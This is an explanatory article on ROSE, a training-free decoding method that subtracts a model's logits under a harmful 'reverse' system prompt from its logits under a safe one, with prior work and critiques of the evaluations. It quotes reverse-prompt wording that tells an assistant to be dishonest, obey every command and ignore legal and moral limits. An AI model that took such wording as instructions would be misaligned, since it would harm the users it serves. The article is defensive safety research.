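# ROSE: reverse prompt contrastive decoding for safer language models

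## Changing a model's output without training it, before 2024

ROSE (reverse prompt contrastive decoding) makes a chat-style language model refuse harmful requests more often, without training it. At each step of writing an answer, the model runs once under instructions to be safe and once under instructions to be harmful, and ROSE subtracts part of the second set of scores from the first. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, reported gains of up to 14 points on safety tests, with general usefulness intact or slightly better. However, *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that decoding methods such as ROSE kept role-playing chatbots safe but weakened their role-playing ability too much.

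### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which measures how well that token would continue the text so far. Write z(v) for the logit of a token v. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

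The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely.

A decoding method then uses the model's probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after excluding the least likely ones. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps only the top tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, tested both methods by having Meta's OPT-13B continue news articles. Greedy decoding produced so much repetition that it scored 0.08 for lexical diversity, against 0.92 for nucleus sampling. Sampled text,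 however, tends to drift off topic.

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. It is part of the model's context, so every logit depends on it. The ROSE experiments used a safe system prompt from Meta's Llama 2. The prompt describes "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and rules out harmful, toxic or illegal content. The baseline in those experiments, "regular decoding", is greedy decoding with this prompt.

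Models follow such prompts because of instruction tuning. A pretrained model only continues text. Developers fine-tune it on instructions and questions paired with suitable answers, and it then answers a question instead of continuing it. Much of the evidence for ROSE comes from Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023 that had no further training after this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further stage. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that get a high reward.

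### The problem in early 2024

RLHF was the usual way to make a model safe, but Zhong and colleagues objected that the training was expensive and unstable and that its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness was fragile. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* that fine-tuning a model later for another task could also remove some of its safety, and the safety work then had to be redone.

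A safe system prompt takes almost no effort by comparison, and it helps. On DangerousQA, a set of 200 harmful questions, Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt raised the share of harmless answers from Alpaca-7B (seven billion parameters) from 25% to 69%, which still left nearly a third harmful. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under a safe system prompt, using 100 questions from each of five harmful-question sets. On average 71.4% of the answers were harmless, ranging from 41.6% for Bloom-7b to 92.4% for Mistral-7b-Instruct. Two of the seven were "uncensored" models, tuned without safety examples, so the average overrepresents models with weak safety training. But *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) also lists Vicuna-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, as a case where the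 safety prompt failed.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) later traced token by token how a prompt can fail, using factual questions instead of harmful ones. They gave a Llama 2 chat model the false premise that the official language of France is English and prompted it to answer from that premise. Then they asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, which is France. The prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, but greedy decoding still chose "French", by a margin of 0.516. By the softmax formula, "French" was then only about 1.7 times as likely as "English", so sampling would sometimes have produced the answer the prompt called for. The prompt had moved the scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change the greedy answer. An obvious remedy is to amplify the prompt's effect on the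 scores, and researchers had been trying versions of this since 2021.

### Provoking a behaviour in order to suppress it

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) began *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* by showing that a model can often label toxic text correctly. They asked models whether a passage contained a threat, profanity or another kind of toxicity. The largest GPT-2 model (OpenAI, 1.5 billion parameters) agreed with an automatic toxicity classifier 72.7% of the time, and the largest T5 model (Google) agreed 87.3% of the time.

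Their decoding method, self-debiasing, puts this ability to use. The model reads the text it has to continue twice, once as it stands and once after a provoking line such as "The following text contains a threat". Let p(v) be the ordinary probability of a token and p⁻(v) its probability after the provoking line. Tokens that the provocation makes more likely are suspect, and the method scales them down:

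new p(v) ∝ p(v) · min(1, exp(λ · [p(v) − p⁻(v)]))

The ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token that the provoking line doesn't make more likely keeps a multiplier of 1. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 under provocation gets a multiplier of 0.37 at λ = 10. At λ = 100 the multiplier would be almost zero, but the method has a minimum of 0.01.

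Schick and colleagues had two main reasons for not taking the simpler approach of telling the model not to write threats. Models of the time handled negation badly. Also, a text that opens with an assurance that it is not racist usually has something to do with race, so the assurance changes the probability of every word that follows. Self-debiasing, by contrast, leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two words unchanged if neither is flagged as undesirable.

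They tested the method on 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text out of many models. GPT-2's average rate across six kinds of toxicity fell from 39.4% to 28.8% at λ = 10 and to 17.6% at λ = 100. The stronger setting raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.5 to 21.4. Even so, human raters who read continuations of 100 prompts found the treated text slightly more fluent than the untreated text. They acknowledged that the method often suppressed harmless words as well.

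### Subtracting a second model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, worked on the logits instead of the probabilities, and used separately trained models where Schick's group had used a prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic online comments and another on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. With z⁻ for the logits of the toxic "anti-expert", z⁺ for those of the non-toxic "expert" and z for those of the untouched base model, the combination is

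new p = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α, the contrast weight, sets how hard the two extra models push. At α = 2 the effect was large. Over 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, the chance of at least one toxic result fell from 52.0% for plain GPT-2 to 12.8%. The text became somewhat less natural: its perplexity, as measured by a larger model, went from about 25 to 32.

One of their ablations is closer to ROSE. It drops the expert and lets the base model stand in for it, so that z⁺ = z and the formula becomes

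new p = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

Toxicity stayed low, with a 19.1% chance of a toxic continuation, but perplexity doubled to 52 and the wording grew less varied. Liu and colleagues suspected that contrasting a toxic model with an ordinary one is less effective than contrasting it with a clean one. For greedy decoding, the formula simplifies to z − [α/(1 + α)]z⁻, because dividing every score by 1 + α does not change which token scores highest. At α = 2, this subtracts two thirds of z⁻ from z.

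Before combining anything, they discarded all tokens outside the base model's nucleus, so the subtraction could only reorder tokens that were already reasonably likely under the base model.

The need for a precaution of this kind became clear with Contrastive Decoding, which had nothing to do with toxicity. Li and colleagues wanted long texts that neither repeat themselves nor drift. Small models have these faults more severely than large ones, so they took a large model and subtracted a small "amateur" of the same family, for example OPT-125M from OPT-13B:

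score(v) = log p(v) − log p⁻(v)

A token's log probability differs from its logit by the same amount for every token, so this is again a subtraction of logits, at full weight.

Used alone, the formula fails in two ways. It can give a high score to a very unlikely token if the token's probability is even lower under the amateur than under the large model. In one of the paper's examples, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of three in a billion under the large model, but it scores highest because it is nearly 40,000 times less likely under the amateur. The formula also gives low scores to obvious continuations. After "unic", both models give the ending that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is close to zero and worse continuations score higher.

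The plausibility constraint repairs both. A token is eligible only if

p(v) ≥ β · max p(w)

where the maximum is the probability of the large model's favourite token and β is 0.1. (Li's group wrote α for this threshold; here α remains the contrast weight.) Every other token gets a score of minus infinity. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5, anything under 0.05 drops out. If it has 0.95, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.095, and the subtraction has no effect at all. Without the constraint the method collapsed. MAUVE, a score for how closely machine text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. With it, human judges preferred the coherence of the output 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling.

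### Subtracting the same model under another prompt

A second model takes up memory, and an anti-expert takes training data. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, did away with it by joining Schick's provoking prompt to the subtraction of logits. Their model was OPT-6.7B. For the unwanted run they placed a sentence before the text announcing that what follows contains stereotypes, threats or profanity. In the present notation their formula is

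new p = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻), with α = 1

which is the expert-free version of DExperts, with a sentence in place of the toxic model. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts of a standard test set the average toxicity score fell from 0.375 to 0.299. An instruction *not* to write such text raised it to 0.441, so the doubts about simply forbidding a behaviour proved justified, at least for this model. OPT-6.7B had no instruction tuning. Alpaca had, and a safe prompt made it a good deal safer.

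Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, did use instruction-tuned models, though what they wanted was better instruction following and not safety. At each step their method takes the token with the highest value of

z(v) − α · z⁻(v)

with α usually at 0.3. Here z comes from the model under the proper instruction, and z⁻ from the same model under a spoiled one. They spoiled instructions by cutting and shuffling the words, by removing the instruction altogether (a null prompt), by substituting random words, or by demanding the reverse: "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." The method has no plausibility constraint.

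On 119 tasks that the models had not been trained on, the opposite instruction gave the best overall score for all four main models, but by small margins. It raised the three-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct from 45.36 to 46.69 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The null prompt, which subtracts a run with no instruction, raised it to 46.35, about three quarters of that gain. Alpaca-7B, which had not been trained on tasks from that collection, gained far more, from 23.61 to 31.38, but the null prompt did almost as well there too. In a test with the null prompt, weights above 0.4 made the answers worse.

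Kim and colleagues explained the method by the anchoring effect, the human tendency to let initial information skew later judgments. A spoiled instruction anchors the model to bad answers, and the subtraction moves it away from them. They also reported a strong correlation between how much an instruction hurt performance when the model followed it directly and how much it helped when they subtracted it.

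### What was left for ROSE to add

ROSE keeps the form z − αz⁻, with z computed under a safe system prompt and z⁻ under a reverse system prompt. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this subtraction could make an assistant refuse dangerous questions it would otherwise answer, using chat models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. This target was new, because Schick's, Liu's and Pei's groups had measured toxicity in continued text, and Kim's group had measured the quality of answers to harmless tasks.

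ROSE's mechanism was not new, and the paper gives an incomplete account of its origins. Self-debiasing, PREADD and Instructive Decoding had already used a prompt in place of a trained toxic model, but the paper's bibliography lists none of them. The paper treats DExperts as the closest prior work and correctly claims to improve on it by replacing the trained toxic model with a prompt and by extending the experiments beyond the small GPT-2.

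ROSE is especially similar to Instructive Decoding. Both methods subtract logits without a plausibility constraint. Both papers compare null, random-word and opposite prompts, invoke the anchoring effect, and report that the prompts that do the most damage on their own help most when subtracted. Zhao and colleagues wrote that ROSE "directly applies Instructive Decoding to LLM safety", and Zhang and colleagues described it in much the same way in 2026, which is fair as a description of the formula. Kim's Instructive Decoding preprint dates from November 2023, so the two groups may have worked in parallel, but self-debiasing had been public for more than two years by then. PREADD is even closer to ROSE in one respect. Under greedy decoding, PREADD's 2z − z⁻ ranks tokens in the same order as z − ½z⁻, and one half is the weight that Zhong and colleagues chose for written answers in ROSE.

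## How ROSE works

Zhong and colleagues released ROSE in February 2024, added pseudo-code in a June revision, and published the paper that August in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The method is a single formula, applied once for every token of the answer:

next-token probabilities = softmax(z − αz⁻)

Here z stands for the model's logits when its input is the safe system prompt, the user's question and the answer so far. The logits z⁻ come from the same model with the same input, except that the reverse prompt replaces the safe one.

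Softmax ignores any constant added to every logit, so the formula also has a version in probabilities:

new p(v) ∝ p(v) / p⁻(v)^α

At α = 0.5, ROSE divides each token's probability under the safe prompt by the square root of its probability under the reverse prompt. The smaller that second probability, the more the division raises the token's score. After rescaling, the tokens that a harmful answer would use are less likely, relative to those it would avoid, than they were under the safe prompt alone.

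### The loop

Zhong and colleagues' pseudo-code runs as follows:

1. Put the safe prompt in front of the question to make one context, and the reverse prompt in front of the same question to make another.
2. Run the model on both contexts and take the next-token logits from each.
3. Multiply the reverse-prompt logits by α and subtract them from the safe-prompt logits.
4. Pick the token with the highest result.
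5. Append this token to the answer and to both contexts, then return to step 2 until the answer is complete.

The formula would also allow sampling in step 4, but the pseudo-code always takes the top token.

Step 5 adds each chosen token to both contexts so that the difference between their scores isolates the effect of the prompts. Suppose ROSE picks "Sorry" as the first token. Under the reverse prompt alone, the model might have begun with "Sure" and gone on to give instructions. If each context kept its own text, ROSE would choose the second token by comparing ways to continue a refusal with ways to continue a harmful answer. Bi and colleagues give this reason for adding each token to both contexts in PromptCD, which uses the same loop. Sharing the text also means that the model never writes out the harmful answer, because under the reverse prompt it only scores possible continuations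 of the text that ROSE has already chosen.

### Three kinds of reverse prompt

Like Kim's group, Zhong and colleagues were motivated by the anchoring effect. They suspected that a system prompt sways a language model much as initial information sways people. If so, a bad prompt should produce bad answers reliably enough to make subtracting them worthwhile. A preliminary test supported this. With greedy decoding and no subtraction, replacing the safe prompt with a reverse prompt cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmless answers on DangerousQA from 69% to 24%. The analogy suggests why a prompt might have a strong effect, but the subtraction doesn't depend on it.

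They wrote three kinds of reverse prompt, all based on the Llama 2 safe prompt:

- **Random words.** ChatGPT kept the sentence structure and filled it with nonsense, so that the assistant became a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler".
- **Opposites.** The key words changed to their opposites. The assistant is now "unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest", and its answers should always include some harmful content.
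- **Manual rewrite.** A person, or ChatGPT on request, rewrote the whole prompt to read more naturally. This assistant is also "flattering", and it "cannot disobey any commands".

The manual version became the default. It orders the model to answer every question and ignore religious, moral and legal limits, whereas the opposites version asks for harmful material. The manual wording is closer to what a user trying to get round a refusal would write. Both versions also invite the model to give false information, so the subtraction should make dishonest answers less likely too.

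### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks a harmful question, and the model's first token can be either "Sorry", which begins a refusal, or "Sure", which begins an answer. The contrast weight α is 0.5.

| Token | Safe-prompt logit | Reverse-prompt logit | ROSE score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 40% | 89% |
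| Sure | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 | 60% | 11% |

Regular decoding would pick "Sure" and comply. ROSE picks "Sorry".

"Sure" leads the other token by 0.4 under the safe prompt and by 5.0 under the reverse prompt. ROSE subtracts half of the second lead from the first, so "Sure" falls behind whenever its lead under the reverse prompt is more than twice its lead under the safe one. At α = 0.7, the lead under the reverse prompt only has to be about 1.4 times as large.

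The formula applies this rule to every question, harmful or not, and it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the question is harmless and "Sure" leads by 3 under the safe prompt. A reverse prompt telling the model to answer everything might raise that lead to 7. ROSE subtracts half of 7, which is more than 3, so it refuses. Or suppose the question is harmful and the model has had enough safety training that the reverse prompt makes it more likely to refuse. "Sorry" might then lead by 2 under the safe prompt and by 5 under the reverse one, and ROSE would turn a refusal into an answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often either happens.

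A third token that makes no sense at the start of an answer, such as "Tuesday", might have a logit of −2.0 under the safe prompt and −10.0 under the reverse prompt. Its probability under the safe prompt is 0.7%. Its ROSE score is −2.0 + 5.0 = 3.0, the highest of the three, which raises its probability to about 60%, so the answer would begin with "Tuesday". A larger weight raises the probability further, to 90% at α = 0.7. If α were below about 0.44, "Sorry" would still have the highest score.

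This is the same fault that gave "NetMessage" the top score in Li and colleagues' experiments. They subtracted the scores of a much smaller model, whereas ROSE uses two prompts to one model, which should usually give rare tokens more similar scores. Large gaps can still occur. When Bi and colleagues added a sentence to a Llama 2 prompt saying that a television writer was a citizen of Bulgaria, the logit of "Bulgaria" rose from 5.6 to 18.5. This is an extreme case, because the added sentence contained the word. But even rare gaps can matter, because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and one bad choice stays in both contexts for the rest of the answer.

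A plausibility constraint at one tenth of the top probability, the setting Li and colleagues used, would remove "Tuesday". The most likely token under the safe prompt is "Sure", at 59%, so the threshold is 5.9%. "Sorry" passes and still wins with 89%. The check can also be done without computing probabilities. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) keep a token if its logit is within ln 10 (about 2.3) of the highest one.

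ROSE's published algorithm has no such threshold, although several related methods, including PromptCD, have one. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a study of how well models follow their system prompts, adds a similar threshold to another prompt-subtraction method. The threshold works well in practice, but with it the method no longer has a simple probabilistic interpretation.

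The constraint limits what ROSE can correct. If "Sure" had a probability of 92% under the safe prompt and "Sorry" had 8%, the threshold would be 9.2%, and the constraint would exclude the refusal along with the nonsense. Without the constraint, ROSE can overturn a harmful choice even when its probability is very high.

### What the contrast weight does

Most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety. After "as soon as", the next word is probably "possible" under either prompt. If the two prompts give exactly the same logits, then z⁻ = z and

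z − αz⁻ = (1 − α)z

For any α below 1, this multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking and the greedy choice don't change.

Sampling is different, because shrinking the logits flattens the probabilities. Developers normally control this with a temperature, a number by which they divide all logits before the softmax. At α = 0.5, ROSE halves the logits, which is the same as sampling at temperature 2. A 90% to 10% split between two candidate tokens becomes 75% to 25%. At α = 0.7, the temperature is about 3.3 and the split is 66% to 34%. Combining ROSE with sampling would therefore produce more random text even where the reverse prompt made no difference, unless developers lowered the temperature to compensate.

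Where the prompts agree, all the scores are zero at α = 1, so every token is equally likely. Above 1 the multiplier is negative, which reverses the ranking and puts the least likely token in the vocabulary first.

Other methods avoid this by giving the wanted logits more weight. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), which ROSE cites, subtracts a run without a supporting document from a run with it, so that the model relies more on the document. Its weights, 1 + α and −α, add up to one, so the scores don't change where the two runs agree. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from image generation, where users write a "negative prompt" describing what they don't want in a picture. Its weights for the wanted and unwanted prompts also add up to one. O'Brien and Lewis explain that this choice separates the strength of the penalty from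 the overall size of the logits, so that temperature can be set independently. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes contrastive decoding with both the extra weight and the plausibility constraint.

For greedy decoding the two forms are interchangeable. Dividing ROSE's scores by 1 − α gives

z + κ(z − z⁻), where κ = α/(1 − α)

In this form κ measures how far ROSE pushes beyond the safe prompt's own logits. It grows much faster than α:

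| α | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.43 | 1 | 2.3 | 9 |

Zhong and colleagues tested nine values of α on Alpaca-7B, from −0.5 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2, using 1,712 multiple-choice questions from CValues, a Chinese benchmark of human values. A negative α adds the reverse-prompt logits instead of subtracting them. Scores were lowest at the negative values and rose steadily up to α = 0.7. The score fell at 1.1, which the authors attribute to serious disturbance of the logits of normal tokens. The reversal above α = 1 accounts for at least part of that disturbance.

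ROSE uses a weight of 0.7 for classification tasks, where the model picks from given options, and 0.5 for generation tasks, where it writes an answer. The paper reports results across different weights only for CValues, so it gives no data to support the choice of 0.5. CValues is also one of the tests used to measure ROSE's gains, and choosing a setting on the test data tends to inflate a method's results. A lower weight for generation does make sense, since a written answer takes many steps and the model could pick an out-of-place token at any of them.

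Even 0.5 is a fairly strong setting compared with related work. O'Brien and Lewis subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from larger Llama models on school maths problems and found that κ = 0.5, equivalent to α = 0.33, generally worked well. At κ = 1, equivalent to α = 0.5, the three smaller Llama models still did better than with regular decoding, but the 65-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.0% to 44.6%. These results may not carry over to ROSE, which subtracts a reverse prompt instead of a small model and is meant to improve safety, not maths. Kim's group subtracted prompts exactly as ROSE does, and in their test with a null prompt the answers got worse above 0.4.

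### Does the wording of the reverse prompt matter?

Zhong and colleagues compared reverse prompts, including a null prompt, by running Alpaca-7B on CValues and on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions in Chinese and English. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Subtracted prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
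| None (regular decoding) | 68.80 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 61.80 |
| Null | 71.42 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 60.04 |
| Random words | 71.72 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.57 |
| Opposites | 72.14 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 63.11 |
| Manual rewrite | 72.49 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 63.60 |

The averages rise as the reverse prompt becomes more harmful, which fits the idea that a more harmful prompt makes a better contrast, but the differences are small. The paper describes all its reverse prompts as consistently and significantly better than the baseline, but random words tied with the baseline on the Chinese questions and did worse on the English ones, and opposites only tied on the English ones. On CValues, all four subtracted prompts helped, and their scores were within about one point of each other. With 1,712 questions, the standard error of a single score is also about one point. Comparing prompts on the same questions reduces the error,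 but the paper gives no significance tests.

The null prompt's poor average comes entirely from SafetyBench, possibly because the safe prompt has almost no effect on the English questions there. Another table in the paper shows that Alpaca-7B scores 59.9 on those questions without the safe prompt and 60.2 with it. Subtracting a run without a system prompt can only amplify the safe prompt's effect, and amplifying so small a difference more than twofold probably amplifies mostly noise. On CValues, where the safe prompt adds 3.0 points, subtracting the null prompt adds another 2.6.

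On DangerousQA, where the model writes its answers, the safe prompt adds 44 points. Zhong's group didn't test the null prompt there. They compared reverse prompts only on multiple-choice tests, where the safe prompt has little effect, so it's unclear whether ROSE needs a reverse prompt for its main purpose, refusing dangerous questions. Later researchers found that a null prompt can work about as well.

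Zhong's group also tested whether the exact phrasing of the manual prompt matters. They used eight rewordings by ChatGPT and tried each on Vicuna-7B, again with CValues. All eight beat regular decoding, and their scores stayed within a narrow range, so a developer doesn't need to search for a perfect phrasing, at least on this kind of test. But the rewordings were all meant to carry the same message, and the result therefore doesn't show which instructions a reverse prompt should contain.

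In their last test of the reverse prompt, they measured how far CValues scores dropped when the model followed various reverse prompts, and how far scores rose when ROSE subtracted them. They report a strong positive correlation, without giving a coefficient, and conclude that ROSE works better when the reverse prompt draws out more undesired answers. The Alpaca-7B figures fit this. The model scores 3.0 points lower on CValues with no system prompt and 4.7 points lower with the manual reverse prompt, while subtracting them raises its score by 2.6 and 3.7 points respectively.

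On DangerousQA, 24% of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmless when the reverse prompt told it to be dishonest and ignore the law, compared with 25% when it had no system prompt. If prompts that make the model more harmful are more useful to subtract, as the correlation suggests, then subtracting the reverse prompt's output should be almost as useful on this test as subtracting the output produced without a system prompt.

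### Two runs per token

ROSE needs no training and no second model, but it runs the model twice for every token. These models are all transformers, in which the internal representation of each word depends on everything before it. Changing the system prompt therefore changes the representations of the question and of the answer so far, so the model can't reuse its computations for the safe prompt when it computes z⁻. Zhong and colleagues list the extra run as a limitation and leave faster versions to future work.

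Sanchez and colleagues, whose method has the same structure, estimate that it almost doubles the computation. The two runs don't depend on each other within a step, so a graphics processor with spare capacity can do them in parallel. The delay for the user can then be less than double, but the extra computation and the memory for a second context are still needed. A small second model adds much less computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that subtracting their 1.5-billion-parameter model from the 65-billion-parameter one adds only 3.25%. ROSE avoids having to find or train such a model, but it needs an extra run of the full-sized model at every step.

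ROSE also requires the logits of the whole vocabulary under both prompts and control over which token comes next. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware has this access, but only the company that runs a closed model can apply ROSE to it. A service that returns only finished text provides neither the logits nor the control. A list of the few most likely tokens wouldn't be enough either, because ROSE needs a token's score under both prompts, and a token high on the safe-prompt list may be missing from the reverse-prompt list.

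## What the authors' own experiments found

Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on five families of open chat models, each in two sizes, from 7 to 20 billion parameters. Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca had only instruction tuning, while InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat also had RLHF. The researchers couldn't find official Alpaca weights, so they trained their own versions from Llama 2 with the original Alpaca data and code. In every comparison, they measured ROSE against regular decoding, which already includes the safe system prompt.

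The paper uses six safety tests and two tests of general ability, but most models took only some of them.

| Test | Size | Format | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | 11,435 questions | Multiple choice | All ten |
| CValues | 1,712 questions | Multiple choice | The five 7B models, Alpaca-13B |
| DangerousQA | 200 questions | Written answers | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7B and 13B |
| HarmfulQA | 1,960 questions | Written answers | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7B and 13B |
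| XSTest, unsafe half | 200 questions | Written answers | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7B and 13B |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 questions | Written answers | Alpaca and Vicuna, 7B and 13B |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 questions | Multiple choice | Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B |
| AlpacaEval (everyday instructions) | 804 instructions | Written answers | Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B |

The paper's evidence that ROSE makes Chinese-Alpaca, InternLM and Qwen safer comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. It reports no written answers from these models to harmful questions.

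### Written answers to harmful questions

The team used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which it found much cheaper than GPT-4, to score the written answers. For DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, the model classified each answer as harmful or not, given the question. For XSTest, it classified each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The scores below are percentages, and higher is safer.

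| Model | Test | Regular decoding | ROSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | DangerousQA | 69.0 | 76.5 | 7.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 75.5 | 8.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | XSTest, unsafe | 76.5 | 88.0 | 11.5 |
| Alpaca-13B | DangerousQA | 71.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 |
| Alpaca-13B | HarmfulQA | 60.3 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | XSTest, unsafe | 74.5 | 85.5 | 11.0 |

ROSE removed between a quarter and a half of the failures that occurred with regular decoding. The largest gain, on HarmfulQA, is the paper's headline result. It is given as 13.98 points in the body of the paper but 13.8 in the abstract, even in the published version.

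The smallest gain, 7.5 points on DangerousQA, is the least certain. It amounts to 15 of 200 questions. If the two scores came from independent samples, the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. Comparing the methods on the same questions is usually more precise, but the paper doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed. HarmfulQA has almost ten times as many questions, and Alpaca-7B's gain there is about six standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

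The safe system prompt accounted for most of Alpaca-7B's safety improvement on DangerousQA. The prompt alone raised the score from 25.0% to 69.0%, and ROSE added 7.5 points, about 15% of the total improvement. A developer with no system prompt would therefore do well to write one first, since a prompt doesn't require a second run of the model, as ROSE does. With both, nearly a quarter of the answers were still harmful.

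The team also had the judge pick the better of ROSE's answer and the regular one. ROSE won more often on all four written tests, for both sizes of Alpaca and Vicuna. The team told the judge to consider which model refused harmful questions more effectively, and how clear and consistent its refusals were. ROSE could therefore win by refusing more firmly, even when both methods refused the question.

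### Can the judge be trusted?

Zhong's group checked gpt-3.5-turbo's judgments by having GPT-4 repeat the comparisons for both Alpaca models on DangerousQA, and by having people compare the two sets of answers from Alpaca-7B. ROSE did better in both checks, by margins close to those from gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, or how often they agreed with gpt-3.5-turbo on individual answers. Neither check covered Vicuna or the other three written tests.

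Answers to questions like those in DangerousQA are probably among the easier ones to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six newer judge models kept to their verdicts when answers were translated into five languages. For questions about violence, crime and self-harm, each judge was 94% to 99% consistent across languages in deciding whether an answer was a refusal. The judges were less consistent on subtler matters such as financial advice. Because the test measured only consistency, it doesn't show whether the verdicts were correct.

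*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. That result overstates the problem for ROSE, because the sample contained only answers to harmful requests, all already flagged as harmful by another automatic judge and many produced by deliberate attacks. But the study also warns that judges become less accurate when a defence changes a model's writing style, and cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. ROSE makes openings such as "Sorry" more likely, so some of its wins may reflect tone. The human comparison in the ROSE experiments makes this less of a concern for Alpaca-7B on DangerousQA.

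There is more reason to doubt the size of the XSTest gains. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues had people label the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then had GPT-4 label the same answers. On the unsafe questions, people counted 97.5% full refusals without a system prompt and 99.5% with one, while GPT-4 counted 72.5% and 85%. The system prompt therefore raised refusals by 2 points in the human labels but by 12.5 points in GPT-4's, probably because it made refusals more explicit. ROSE's gains on the same questions were 11 and 11.5 points, and Zhong's group used the same three categories with a weaker judge. GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as the human labellers, so the direction of ROSE's result is more trustworthy than its size.

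### Smaller gains on multiple choice

ROSE's gains on SafetyBench were small, but all ten models improved in both languages. Their average scores rose by between 0.4 and 3.7 points, with a mean gain of 1.06 points for the 7B models and 1.10 for the larger ones.

The average scores improved consistently, as the paper claims, but 38 of the 140 category scores behind them fell. In Chinese, Alpaca-13B did worse on five of the seven categories, including illegal activities and offensiveness, and its average rose mainly because its score for unfairness and bias went from 52.5 to 63.2. The two Qwen models did worse on 13 of their 28 category scores. Most of the drops were under a point and may be noise, but a developer who cares about one kind of harm can't assume that ROSE will help with it.

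On CValues the gains varied much more between models:

| Model | Regular decoding | ROSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68.81 | 72.49 | 3.68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.89 | 67.82 | 2.93 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-7B | 80.37 | 84.22 | 3.85 |
| InternLM-chat-7B | 85.28 | 85.92 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 89.19 | 89.25 | 0.06 |

Qwen's gain amounts to one more correct answer out of 1,712. The creators of CValues withheld its safety prompts for ethical and legal reasons, so these questions test what the benchmark calls responsibility. Another table in the paper gives Vicuna-7B's regular score as 80.37, the same as Chinese-Alpaca-7B's, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

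The size of ROSE's gains on multiple choice doesn't establish how much, if at all, it would improve the same models' written answers. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 models on the same safety questions in both formats. Qwen-7B gave safe written answers 97% of the time but reliably chose the safe option only 55% of the time. For Vicuna-7B, the figures were 89% and 25%. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in every order. But on science questions, the average gap between the formats was only about 5 points. Wang's group then fine-tuned two other models on safe written answers until both scored 100% on the written questions. On multiple choice, one improved by 12 points and the other got 4 points worse.

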